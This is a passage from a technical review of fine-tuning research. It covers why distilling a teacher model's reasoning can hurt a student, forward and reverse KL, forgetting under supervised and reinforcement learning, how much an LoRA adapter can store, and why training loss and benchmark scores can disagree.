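| TESSY | 62.9 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

Training on the teacher's solutions hurt the student's performance less outside programming. The student's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 60.2% to 55.8%, and its scores on three mathematics sets changed by less than three points.

Huang and colleagues also trained with LoRA for nine passes, at rank 8 and α = 16 (γ = 2). Scores on LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench dropped substantially and ended well below those of full fine-tuning. The study's other experiments all used full fine-tuning.

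### Why unfamiliar wording could do harm

GPT-OSS-120B tends to start its reasoning with phrases like "We need to solve", while Qwen3-8B starts with "Okay, let's see". Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the teacher's solution, whether or not it helps solve the problem. Huang and colleagues therefore split the training loss into one part for capability tokens, such as code and numbers, and another for style tokens, such as "wait" and "but".

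Style tokens can dominate the updates because the student finds the teacher's choices improbable. A model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the training token's score as p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the student gives the teacher's next piece of code a probability of 0.95 and the teacher's opening "We" a probability of 0.01. The gradients have sizes 0.05 and 0.99, so the one for "We" is about 20 times as large, although the word makes no difference to the program.

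The same weights produce the wording and the reasoning, so an update that changes one can disturb the other. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a simple classifier, which scores each reply by adding a score for its meaning to a score for its wording. Suppose the right answer is "no", and the scores for meaning are 2 for "no" and 1 for "yes". If training on earlier examples has added 1.5 to the score for the wording "Yes, certainly", that reply now scores 2.5, and the classifier chooses it even though every training example was correct. The proof assumes a linear model with no initial preference between wordings, so it shows that the mechanism is possible, not that it caused the loss in Qwen3-8B.

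Reducing the weight of all improbable tokens would be a crude remedy. Xie and colleagues point out that a token may be improbable because the model doesn't yet know what the training is meant to teach. A useful method has to distinguish these tokens from ones that are improbable only because they express a familiar idea in unfamiliar words.

### Letting the student write the connecting text

TESSY tries to make this distinction by having the two models write each solution together:

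1. The student starts, because solutions usually open with a stylistic phrase. It writes up to 20 tokens.
2. A small classifier finds where the connecting text ends, and the program discards everything after that point.
3. The teacher continues with the reasoning, again up to 20 tokens at a time, until a second classifier detects a return to connecting text.
4. The models alternate until the working is complete. The student then writes the final answer alone.

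The teacher still wrote about 78% of the tokens, yet training on these solutions improved all four of the student's programming scores. The scores first fell, returned to their starting level by the third pass and then rose above it.

Some other tests also suggest that the mismatch matters. Huang and colleagues put a separate system prompt (an instruction at the start of the input) before the teacher's solutions in training and used it again in testing. This raised the score from 22.1% to 24.7% on LiveCodeBench-Pro and from 8.7% to 14.0% on OJBench. (The paper's text swaps the two gains, but its table of scores supports the order given here.) The right prompt could therefore recover part of the lost performance without further training. Asking the teacher to imitate the student's style didn't prevent the damage, perhaps because a prompt has little effect on the style of such long reasoning.

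Style alone doesn't explain some of the other results. The student lost 4.5 points on OJBench after training on solutions it had written itself with the teacher's answer in view. The wording was its own, though seeing the answer may have encouraged shortcuts in its reasoning. The student scored lowest on the two LiveCodeBench editions after training on its own working combined with the teacher's final answers, so the damage didn't simply increase with the amount of teacher text.

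After training on TESSY's solutions, the student scored 25.4% on OJBench when it had written the final answers itself and 11.9% when the teacher had written them. Huang and colleagues treat this as a conflict of style. But the final answer contains the program that the tests run, so the code had changed as well as the connecting phrases.

The similarity between a teacher's wording and the student's also predicts the harm poorly. GPT-OSS-120B and another teacher, DeepSeek-R1, were about equally similar to the student on a measure based on word frequencies (0.849 and 0.846), but TESSY beat the teacher's own solutions by almost 17 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by only 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1.

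Length is another possible cause. The teacher's solutions were on average about 7,600 tokens longer than TESSY's, and the tests limited the student's reasoning to 40,000 tokens. A student that has learned to write at the teacher's length may reach that limit before it produces a program. The teacher had this problem on OJBench. With a 40,000-token limit, its solutions scored 11 points below TESSY's, but with a 64,000-token limit they scored slightly higher. Testing the fine-tuned students with a higher limit would help show how much of the loss came from length.

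The loss also depends on the student. The same teacher's solutions raised the OJBench score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 5.8% to 11.4%, and slightly improved Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B. TESSY improved both models more than the teacher's solutions did. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B suffered more than the Llama model because its earlier training had been more thorough. The version of Qwen3-8B from before that training improved with either kind of data, but still ended up about 11 points behind the ordinary Qwen3-8B.

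### Forward and reverse KL divergence

TESSY is a partial version of a more general idea, which is to train a model on text close to what it would write itself. Much of the research on this idea measures closeness with the KL divergence, the measure behind the replay penalty described earlier. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical. Otherwise the order matters, because the average uses P's probabilities. Suppose the teacher opens half its solutions with "Okay" and half with "We", while the student uses "Okay" 99% of the time and "We" 1% of the time. With natural logarithms,

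KL(teacher‖student) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(student‖teacher) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

If the teacher is the target, the first is the forward KL divergence and the second is the reverse. If the student instead uses "We" only 0.01% of the time, the forward divergence rises to 3.91, but the reverse rises only to 0.69. This is because forward KL heavily penalises a model for rarely doing something the target often does, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for often doing something the target rarely does.

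Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence from the training data to the model. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, and it minimises a reverse KL divergence when it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that forward KL uses samples from the target, while reverse KL uses samples from the model. Text from the current version of the model is called on-policy data, and a teacher's solutions are off-policy.

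On-policy training favours solutions near the starting model. Suppose a model gives a correct program in its own wording 50% of the time, a wrong program in its own wording 49% of the time, and a correct program in the teacher's wording 1% of the time. Removing the wrong programs and rescaling the rest gives 98% correct programs in the model's own wording and 2% in the teacher's. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is log(1/0.51) ≈ 0.67. A model that always wrote a correct program in the teacher's wording would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.61.

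*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that keeping only a model's correct attempts gives the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the model's own. It extends the result to a whole run of reinforcement learning, but under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

### Does on-policy data prevent forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, trying dozens of settings for each. For supervised fine-tuning, they used solutions from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and from GPT-4o in science. They found that reinforcement learning could improve the new task with almost no loss on six unrelated benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lost much more of the model's old abilities to reach similar scores on the new task.

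Reinforcement learning's advantage seems to depend more on the source of the text than on the use of wrong answers. The researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. An on-policy method that used only correct attempts did about as well as full reinforcement learning, which also learns from wrong ones. An off-policy method that used both correct and incorrect answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

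Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. In the image classifier, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%, even when weighted by an estimate of curvature. The researchers also calculated which correct labels were closest to the classifier's existing predictions, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so supervised training isn't harmful in itself.

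*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) made similar comparisons on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points. Losses are averages over tasks other than the target, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
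|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

These results support the view that training on another model's text can damage existing abilities. But they don't reproduce the main finding, that Qwen3-8B got worse at the task it was trained on, because supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the target task in every row.

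Training on the model's own text doesn't always prevent forgetting, either. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on correct general-knowledge answers that it had written before training, its scores on other tasks fell by 14.0 points. Training on the larger model's answers lowered them by 11.9 points, even though the KL divergence was three times as large. Across all their experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. As a model changes during training, its old answers become less like what it would write now. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass caused little or no forgetting.

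Neither study is direct evidence about LoRA. Shenfeld and colleagues found that every method changed the weights at full rank, which an ordinary adapter can't do. Chen and colleagues list no adapter settings among their training settings.

A simple formula shows how supervised training can push out old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, consider a model that shows its old behaviour with probability β and the new behaviour otherwise. If the two don't overlap and the model already produces the new behaviour correctly, the forward KL divergence on new data alone is

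log [1/(1 − β)]

The loss is 1.39 at β = 0.75, 0.69 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0, so training steadily removes the old behaviour. Reverse KL avoids this in the paper's analysis, but its target includes the old behaviour. If a share λ of the training data shows the old behaviour, supervised fine-tuning also keeps it with probability λ. The formula therefore supports replaying old data as much as it supports reinforcement learning.

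### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget, including solutions it found earlier in the same run. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) recorded each test problem's success rate throughout training. They define the unrecovered loss as the average gap between a problem's best success rate so far and its current one. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics, the best rates were on average 28.2 points above the starting rates, but the unrecovered loss at the end was 17.5 points. The losses were not visible in the overall score, which still rose by 10.7 points.

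They trace part of this to the changing mix of on-policy data. A problem provides no training signal once all the attempts at it succeed or all of them fail, and the attempts change as the model does. To isolate this effect, they fine-tuned models on successful solutions collected during reinforcement learning, either in their original order or shuffled. For Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics, the original order caused an unrecovered loss of 7.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the shuffled order. The original order also led to a smaller share of problems being solved at least once in 64 attempts, 51.9% compared with 59.4%.

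Replaying earlier successes reduced the loss in reinforcement learning, too. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it lowered the unrecovered loss to 4.5 points and raised the final score from 34.4% to 41.3%. A KL penalty was less reliable, because it holds the model near its starting point and doesn't specifically protect solutions found later.

Both findings can be true because Shen and colleagues measured losses on the kind of problem the model was training on, while the earlier studies mostly measured losses on other tasks. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting on other tasks when the new behaviour was far enough from anything the model already did.

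### A small adapter with an untuned learning rate

Huang and colleagues suggest that the LoRA result may arise because even small weight changes do disproportionate harm to a reasoning model, or because LoRA is too limited to adapt to such different text. A badly chosen learning rate is another plausible explanation. They report a single rate of 0.00005 for all experiments. If that rate suited full fine-tuning, it was probably too low for LoRA, since Schulman found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times higher.

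Rank 8 may also have been too low for 80,000 long solutions. *VeriThinker* (2025) used ranks of 128 and 256 to balance underfitting against forgetting in three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its learning rate was even lower, at 0.00003. However, it trained the models to check solutions, so its settings may not suit this task.

A small or slow-learning adapter can explain why the scores didn't improve, but it doesn't by itself explain why they fell, since an adapter that had learned nothing would have left them at 25.4% and 18.8%. Scores also dropped temporarily during full fine-tuning on TESSY's data. A slow-learning adapter could still be in a similar dip after nine passes, having disrupted the old way of reasoning without yet learning the new one. This is a conjecture, because the researchers plotted that recovery for TESSY's data and not for the teacher's own solutions.

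Other research gives little reason to expect LoRA to prevent the damage. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA forgot about as much as full fine-tuning when both had learned the same amount. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) also trained student models on stronger models' solutions, but it used full fine-tuning for students below 14 billion parameters and LoRA for larger ones, so its results can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size.

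A better test would train adapters on the teacher's solutions at several ranks and learning rates, and measure the programming scores after each pass. If the scores recover at higher ranks or learning rates, the original adapter was probably too small or learned too slowly. If every adapter that fits the teacher's solutions well still scores below the starting model, the solutions are the more likely cause.

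## Teaching a model new facts: what is gained, what is lost and how much an adapter can hold

Companies often fine-tune a model to teach it new facts, such as product details or regulations. In one experiment, a small Qwen model lost about as many old answers with LoRA as with full fine-tuning when it had learned the same number of new ones. The adapter could hold hundreds of times as much information as the new answers contained, so lack of room can't explain the loss. A higher rank helps when an adapter is full, but filling one takes a lot of text.

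### Counting learned and forgotten questions

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers sampled between 1,096 and 1,555 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests: MMLU (school and university subjects), MedQA (medical licensing exams), ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. For each test, the model first answered every question. The researchers then trained it for up to 25 passes on the questions it got wrong and held out the ones it got right to measure forgetting. A question counts as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right, and as forgotten if it changed from right to wrong.

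| Test | Wrong at start | Right at start | Learned: full | Learned: LoRA | Forgotten: full | Forgotten: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 678 | 877 | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA | 704 | 568 | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-Challenge | 324 | 946 | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CommonsenseQA | 272 | 824 | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |

In the paper's MedQA experiment, LoRA fine-tuning taught the model to answer 27.4% of the 704 questions it had got wrong, but made it forget the answers to 50.4% of the 568 it had got right. The number of correct answers fell from 568 to 475, even though training had given the model the answer to every question it had missed.

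Over all four tests, full fine-tuning forgot 703 questions and LoRA forgot 705. The two methods had learned almost the same number, so this comparison doesn't favor LoRA for learning less, as the BERT experiment described earlier probably did.

The training recipe limits how far the result applies. The LoRA runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while most people fine-tune with Adam or AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight. In full fine-tuning, switching from SGD to Adam raised the number of questions learned from 549 to 1,937 out of 1,978, while the number forgotten barely changed, from 703 to 695. The paper has no matching LoRA run with Adam, so LoRA and full fine-tuning might compare differently under the usual recipe. The LoRA result is also limited to rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices.

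The choice of training questions may also have exaggerated the forgetting. The model had originally got every training question wrong, so it could lower its loss by learning to avoid its first choice, which would also spoil answers that were right. One run of full fine-tuning used the missed questions from all four tests together. The model learned 94.9% of them but forgot 91.7% of the questions it had originally got right. That left it right on only 8.3% of those, when random guessing would have got at least 20%. Learning to avoid its old answers could explain a score that far below chance, but losing the facts can't.

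Much of the learning was also specific to the training questions. When the researchers held back half of the missed MedQA questions from training, full fine-tuning corrected only 9.7% of that half.

### Why some answers are lost and others survive

A first-order approximation helps to predict which answers a model will lose. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new questions and g_old the gradient on a question the model already gets right. After one SGD step with learning rate η,

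change in loss on the old question ≈ −η g_oldᵀg_new

The loss rises if the two gradients point in opposing directions. The earlier curvature formula left out this term because the average gradient is near zero after pretraining, but the gradient for a single question usually isn't.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_old = (2, 1) and g_new = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so a step with η = 0.1 raises the loss on the old question by 0.1. The change to the first weight adds 0.2 to that loss, and the change to the second subtracts 0.1. Updating only the second weight would lower the loss on both the old and new questions, but the loss on the new question would fall by half as much as it does when both weights are updated.

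*Collaborative Parameter Learning* tests this prediction with full fine-tuning. It takes the MedQA questions whose gradients opposed the new ones and divides them into thirds by the strength of that opposition. The model forgot 62.8% of the questions in the most opposed third and 20.6% in the least opposed third. On MMLU, it forgot 48.9% and 1.4%, respectively.

The paper's method updates only the weights whose gradients agree. With gradients for all the old questions, the model forgot none of them. In a fairer test, the method had gradients for only half of the old questions. On MedQA, the model forgot 11.6% of the other half, compared with 50.4% under full fine-tuning and 20.4% with replay. It also learned 243 new answers, compared with 124 with replay. The method selected from all the model's weights in these tests, so they don't show whether the same selection would work inside an adapter.

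### Invented answers and facts the model can't use

Teaching a model new facts can also make it less accurate about other things. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-M, a Google model, on questions to be answered from memory, and varied the share of facts that the model didn't already know. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown ones, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known. The study did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

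In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on varying numbers of new facts. They got the best results when they mixed in facts the model already knew. This fits the suspicion about the Qwen experiment, whose training data contained only questions the model had missed. Even with known facts mixed in, though, scores on outside question-answering benchmarks fell.

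Pletenev and colleagues also found that a model could fall back on a few common answers when the training data was biased towards certain people or places. The fine-tuned models were more confident and rarely declined to answer. Tests that cover only the newly taught facts would miss both changes.

A model may also recall two facts without being able to combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, pretrained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. After LoRA fine-tuning, the models correctly answered questions about when someone was born or who their friend was at least 93% of the time. They were almost always wrong when asked for the birthday of a person's friend without writing out intermediate steps. Fine-tuning on such combined questions raised accuracy to only 8% for the group of people the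 questions covered, and accuracy stayed at 1% for everyone else.

Raising the LoRA rank made no difference. Full fine-tuning taught the models to answer the combined questions about people in the fine-tuning data, but caused severe forgetting about the others. Adding combined statements to the pretraining text worked much better, with accuracy of up to 76% on new questions, though again only for people who had appeared in such statements. The models had learned the individual facts in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't directly test facts added by an adapter. It shows that a larger adapter won't necessarily supply a skill the model didn't develop in pretraining.

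### Measuring an adapter's capacity in bits

To judge whether an adapter is large enough for its training data, we need to measure both in the same unit, bits. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so training that raises the probability from 1/8 to 1/2 reduces this from 3 bits to 1. With ordinary text, part of the reduction comes from learning general patterns and part from memorising that particular text.

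In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random text, which has no patterns to learn and so can only be memorized. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Encoding one of these tokens without memorizing it takes log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 204 bits, it has stored 500 bits about it. The researchers tried larger and larger sets of sequences and took the highest total number of bits stored as the adapter's capacity. The table gives results for a model with 2.2 million weights.

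| What was trained | Trained weights | Bits stored per trained weight |
|---|---|---|
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | 2,215,000 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

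Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, and the figures were still rising when training stopped. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) reports a close figure for whole language models, 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. Tan and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 adapter on all the matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model would have about 40 million weights and could hold at least 10 megabytes of incompressible data.

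An adapter's placement matters as well as its size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the feed-forward matrices stored 2.27 bits per weight, while one of similar size on the attention matrices stored 0.53. At a higher learning rate the attention adapter stored nothing measurable, so training difficulties may explain some of the gap. Schulman found a similar pattern with real data on Llama-3.1-8B, where an attention-only adapter at rank 256 did worse than a feed-forward adapter at rank 128, although both had about 250 million weights.

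An adapter trained on too much data can store less than one trained on a smaller amount. A rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 93% of the information in 1,600 random sequences and 54% in 3,200, but none in 6,400. The zero is partly a result of how Tan and colleagues measure storage. Before fine-tuning, the model needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence because it had been trained on normal text, and their measure counts nothing as stored until the adapter brings this below 704. Even so, the adapter trained on 6,400 sequences was useless for recalling any of them.

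The failure is milder on real datasets. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass through instruction and reasoning data, using ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate separately for each rank. High-rank LoRA reduced the loss about as fast as full fine-tuning throughout. Lower-rank adapters matched this pace at first, then improved more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks.

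This is the main evidence that LoRA can match full fine-tuning until the data exceeds the adapter's capacity. It concerns how well the models learned the new data, not what they forgot. Schulman also found that, on a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size (the number of examples per training step) increased, and that raising the rank did not close the gap.

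### Estimating the rank a dataset needs

These figures allow a rough estimate of the rank needed to memorise a dataset:

rank ≈ (tokens × bits per token) / (bits per weight × weights per unit of rank)

Schulman estimates that typical training text carries about 1 bit of information per token and that a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, each unit of rank holds about 6 million bits. Memorising 100 million tokens would then need a rank of 100/6 ≈ 17, while a handbook of one million tokens would fit easily at rank 1. By the same reasoning, a Llama-2-7B adapter would need a rank of about 4,000 to memorise the 20 billion tokens of Python code discussed earlier, where the highest rank tested was 256.

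The estimate is for memorising the text word for word, and a model usually needs much less capacity to learn something useful from it. Text full of unfamiliar names and numbers, though, takes more than 1 bit per token to memorise. A user can measure the total number of bits by running the starting model over the data and adding up −log₂ p for every token that will be trained on.

*Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) builds a more exact method on the same idea. It is a post by Engram, a company that trains customised models for individual users, about its own research. The post derives a formula for how many bits an adapter of a given rank can learn. Because theory can't predict how a deep network will behave, the researchers also calibrated the method on full models, using synthetic datasets that take a known number of bits to encode with the starting model. In one example, a rank-6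 adapter stored 6.67 of the 6.75 kilobytes in its training data. Engram reports that the method accurately predicts the rank that real datasets need.

The rough estimate above assumes that every weight stores the same amount at any rank. According to Engram, LoRA stores less per weight as the rank rises, so the estimate would give too low a rank for large datasets. Tan and colleagues found that storage per weight rises instead, from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. The increase was just as large when the starting model had random weights, which suggests that it doesn't come from small adapters using more of their capacity to override a pretrained model's expectation of normal text. The two results come from different models and different kinds of synthetic data, and nobody has yet reconciled them, so it is safer to treat a calculated rank as a starting point and try the next rank up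 as well.

### When a higher rank helps

An adapter that is too small fails to learn all the new facts. Raising the rank gives it more capacity but doesn't reliably protect the model's existing knowledge, which can be damaged even when the adapter is large enough to learn all the new facts.

The rank-16 attention adapter in the Qwen experiment had more than enough capacity for the 704 MedQA answers. Choosing one of four letters takes 2 bits, so the answers contain about 1,400 bits. Allowing 10 bits per answer, to account for the model's confidence in its wrong answers, raises the total to about 7,000. The adapter had about 4.4 million weights. At 0.53 bits per weight, the low rate measured for attention adapters, it could hold about 2.3 million bits, more than 300 times the higher estimate. The model still learned only 193 answers and forgot 286.

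Low recall can therefore have causes other than rank. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) points out that comparing ranks doesn't show whether a smaller adapter lacked capacity or was harder to train. The optimizer is one possible cause, since full fine-tuning learned all 704 MedQA answers with Adam.

An adapter can also fail to store a fact because the training data repeats it too few times. Tan and colleagues hid 36 random eight-digit numbers in the training data of a rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained it for three passes. Each number contained 26.4 bits, and the adapter had 2.2 million weights to store under a thousand bits in total. When a number appeared once in the data, the adapter stored only 4.5 bits of it, which left the model with roughly a one in four million chance of producing the whole number. When a number appeared 16 times, the adapter stored 23.8 bits,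 which raised the chance to about one in six. For rare facts like these, repeating each one in the training data would help more than a higher rank.

Reinforcement learning stored none of these numbers. It can only reward answers that the model produces, and the model never guessed an eight-digit number correctly. This makes reinforcement learning a poor way to teach facts the model doesn't know. But it needs very little capacity. Schulman estimates that it supplies about 1 bit per attempt, so 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in those experiments, so an adapter that small is enough to improve a skill the model already has.

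A higher rank helps when an adapter is full. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that accuracy at a fixed rank fell as the number of facts grew, while higher-rank adapters memorised more and stayed accurate over larger sets of facts. The highest ranks stored the most in total but could waste parameters.

The effect of rank on old knowledge is less clear. In the experiments described earlier, forgetting rose with rank, fell with it or barely changed, often because the learning rate changed too. In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on MedQA and tested it on the 57 subjects in MMLU. At low ranks, the model forgot about equally across subjects. Above a certain rank, forgetting depended on how close the subject was to medicine. Changing the rank can therefore change which subjects the model forgets most, and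 an average over all 57 might not show this.

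## Training loss improves while benchmark scores fall

A model can get better at predicting the kind of text it is trained on while its benchmark scores fall. Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, found this in TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open chat model. Its loss on new instruction data fell by about a third, but it lost up to 7.4 percentage points on a reading test. This can happen because loss and accuracy measure different things. A lower score may also reflect a change in how the model answers, and several experiments have recovered knowledge that fine-tuning seemed to have erased.

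### The TinyLlama experiment

Franklin was studying federated learning, in which several organisations or devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains an adapter on its own examples and sends it to a central server, which combines the adapters and sends the result back. Franklin mainly wanted to measure how much network traffic each way of combining adapters requires.

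The experiment simulated ten participants sharing 3,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They trained rank-16 adapters on some of the attention matrices for 15 rounds, making one pass through the data per round. The loss on 500 other Alpaca examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.33 and 1.36, depending on how the server combined the adapters.

Franklin then tested three of the combining methods on benchmarks, and repeated the tests with the larger Llama-3.2-3B. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and ARC-Easy contains the easier science questions from ARC. Scores are percentages, and ranges cover the three methods.

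| Test | TinyLlama before | TinyLlama after | Llama 3B before | Llama 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.6 | 55.2–56.2 | 70.6 | 73.6–73.9 |
| HellaSwag | 44.8 | 42.0 | 54.0 | 53.5–53.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 27.4 | 24.6–25.2 | 83.2 | 83.6–83.9 |

Each TinyLlama score is weak evidence on its own because it comes from a single training run and 500 questions. The drop on HellaSwag, for example, is a net loss of 14 answers. On ARC-Easy, TinyLlama started barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall. The BoolQ drop, of 32 to 37 answers, is the most convincing. The Llama scores, by contrast, are averages over three runs.

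Franklin suggests that TinyLlama may be too small to learn the instruction data without losing other abilities, but acknowledges that two model sizes and one dataset aren't enough to establish this. The models also differed in prior tuning, since the study lists a chat-tuned version of TinyLlama and a plain Llama-3.2-3B. The three methods did about equally well, so the choice between them probably didn't cause the losses. But all three were federated, and ordinary LoRA training on the same data might have given a different result.

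Franklin also left out the inputs, such as passages to summarise, that about 40% of Alpaca's examples include. On these examples, the model was trained to answer without the text that the answer depended on, which is poor preparation for a reading test like BoolQ. This can't fully explain the drop on BoolQ, though, because the Llama model improved after training on the same data.

### Why loss and accuracy can disagree

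The loss in these experiments is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each one, so a word that decides the answer counts no more than any other. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and only one, "yes" or "no", determines whether it is right. Before training, the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.6 and each of the other 19 tokens 0.2. The loss is (19 × 1.61 + 0.51)/20 ≈ 1.55. After training, all 20 tokens have a probability of 0.4. The loss falls to 0.92, but the model now gives the wrong word a higher probability than the correct one.

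Franklin's loss also covers the prompt tokens, including the fixed headings that introduce each instruction and response. A model can lower this loss by learning to predict the headings and the usual wording of Alpaca's instructions, neither of which improves its answers.

Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first. With two options, the model's answer is still correct if the right option's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.6, but becomes wrong if it falls from 0.51 to 0.49. Loss can therefore improve or worsen a great deal without changing the score.

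Held-out loss can also improve while benchmark scores fall if the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. Testing on them helps detect memorisation, but Franklin's held-out loss shows only that TinyLlama had learned to predict Alpaca text.

The mismatch can affect which checkpoint of a model to keep. In *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke (2025) saved the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss from each training run. They noticed that this checkpoint was not always the best at the task, and that scores varied by about two points between runs and checkpoints.

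### A change in the default answer

TinyLlama scored 62.6% on BoolQ before instruction tuning. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 62%, because that is the share of BoolQ questions whose answer is "yes". Franklin suggests that TinyLlama initially relied on a bias towards "yes", and that instruction tuning weakened that bias.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If a model ignores the passage and answers "yes" at random a share q of the time, its expected accuracy is

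0.62q + 0.38(1 − q)

This is 62% when q = 1 and 56% when q = 0.75. A model with no reading ability could therefore lose as much accuracy as TinyLlama did if it went from always answering "yes", which happens to suit this test, to answering "no" to a quarter of the questions.

The scores fit this explanation but don't prove that TinyLlama behaved this way. To check, a researcher would need the share of "yes" answers before and after training, or separate accuracies for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". Balanced accuracy, the average of those two accuracies, would be 50% for any model that ignored the passage, however often it said "yes".

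### Training with and without written reasoning

LoRA can help or hurt depending on what the model has to write. In *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to decide whether a statement follows from a clinical-trial report or contradicts it. One of their five prompts asked for the label directly, and the other four asked for different kinds of written reasoning first. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a separate rank-8 adapter on 500 of the correct ones.

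They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives the model finds). The table gives F1 averaged over the two labels and four models.

| What the prompt asks for | Before LoRA | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| The label only | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.591 | 0.677 |
| Reasoning alternating with checks | 0.584 | 0.663 |
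| A draft, a critique and a revision | 0.542 | 0.642 |
| A translation into symbols | 0.522 | 0.640 |

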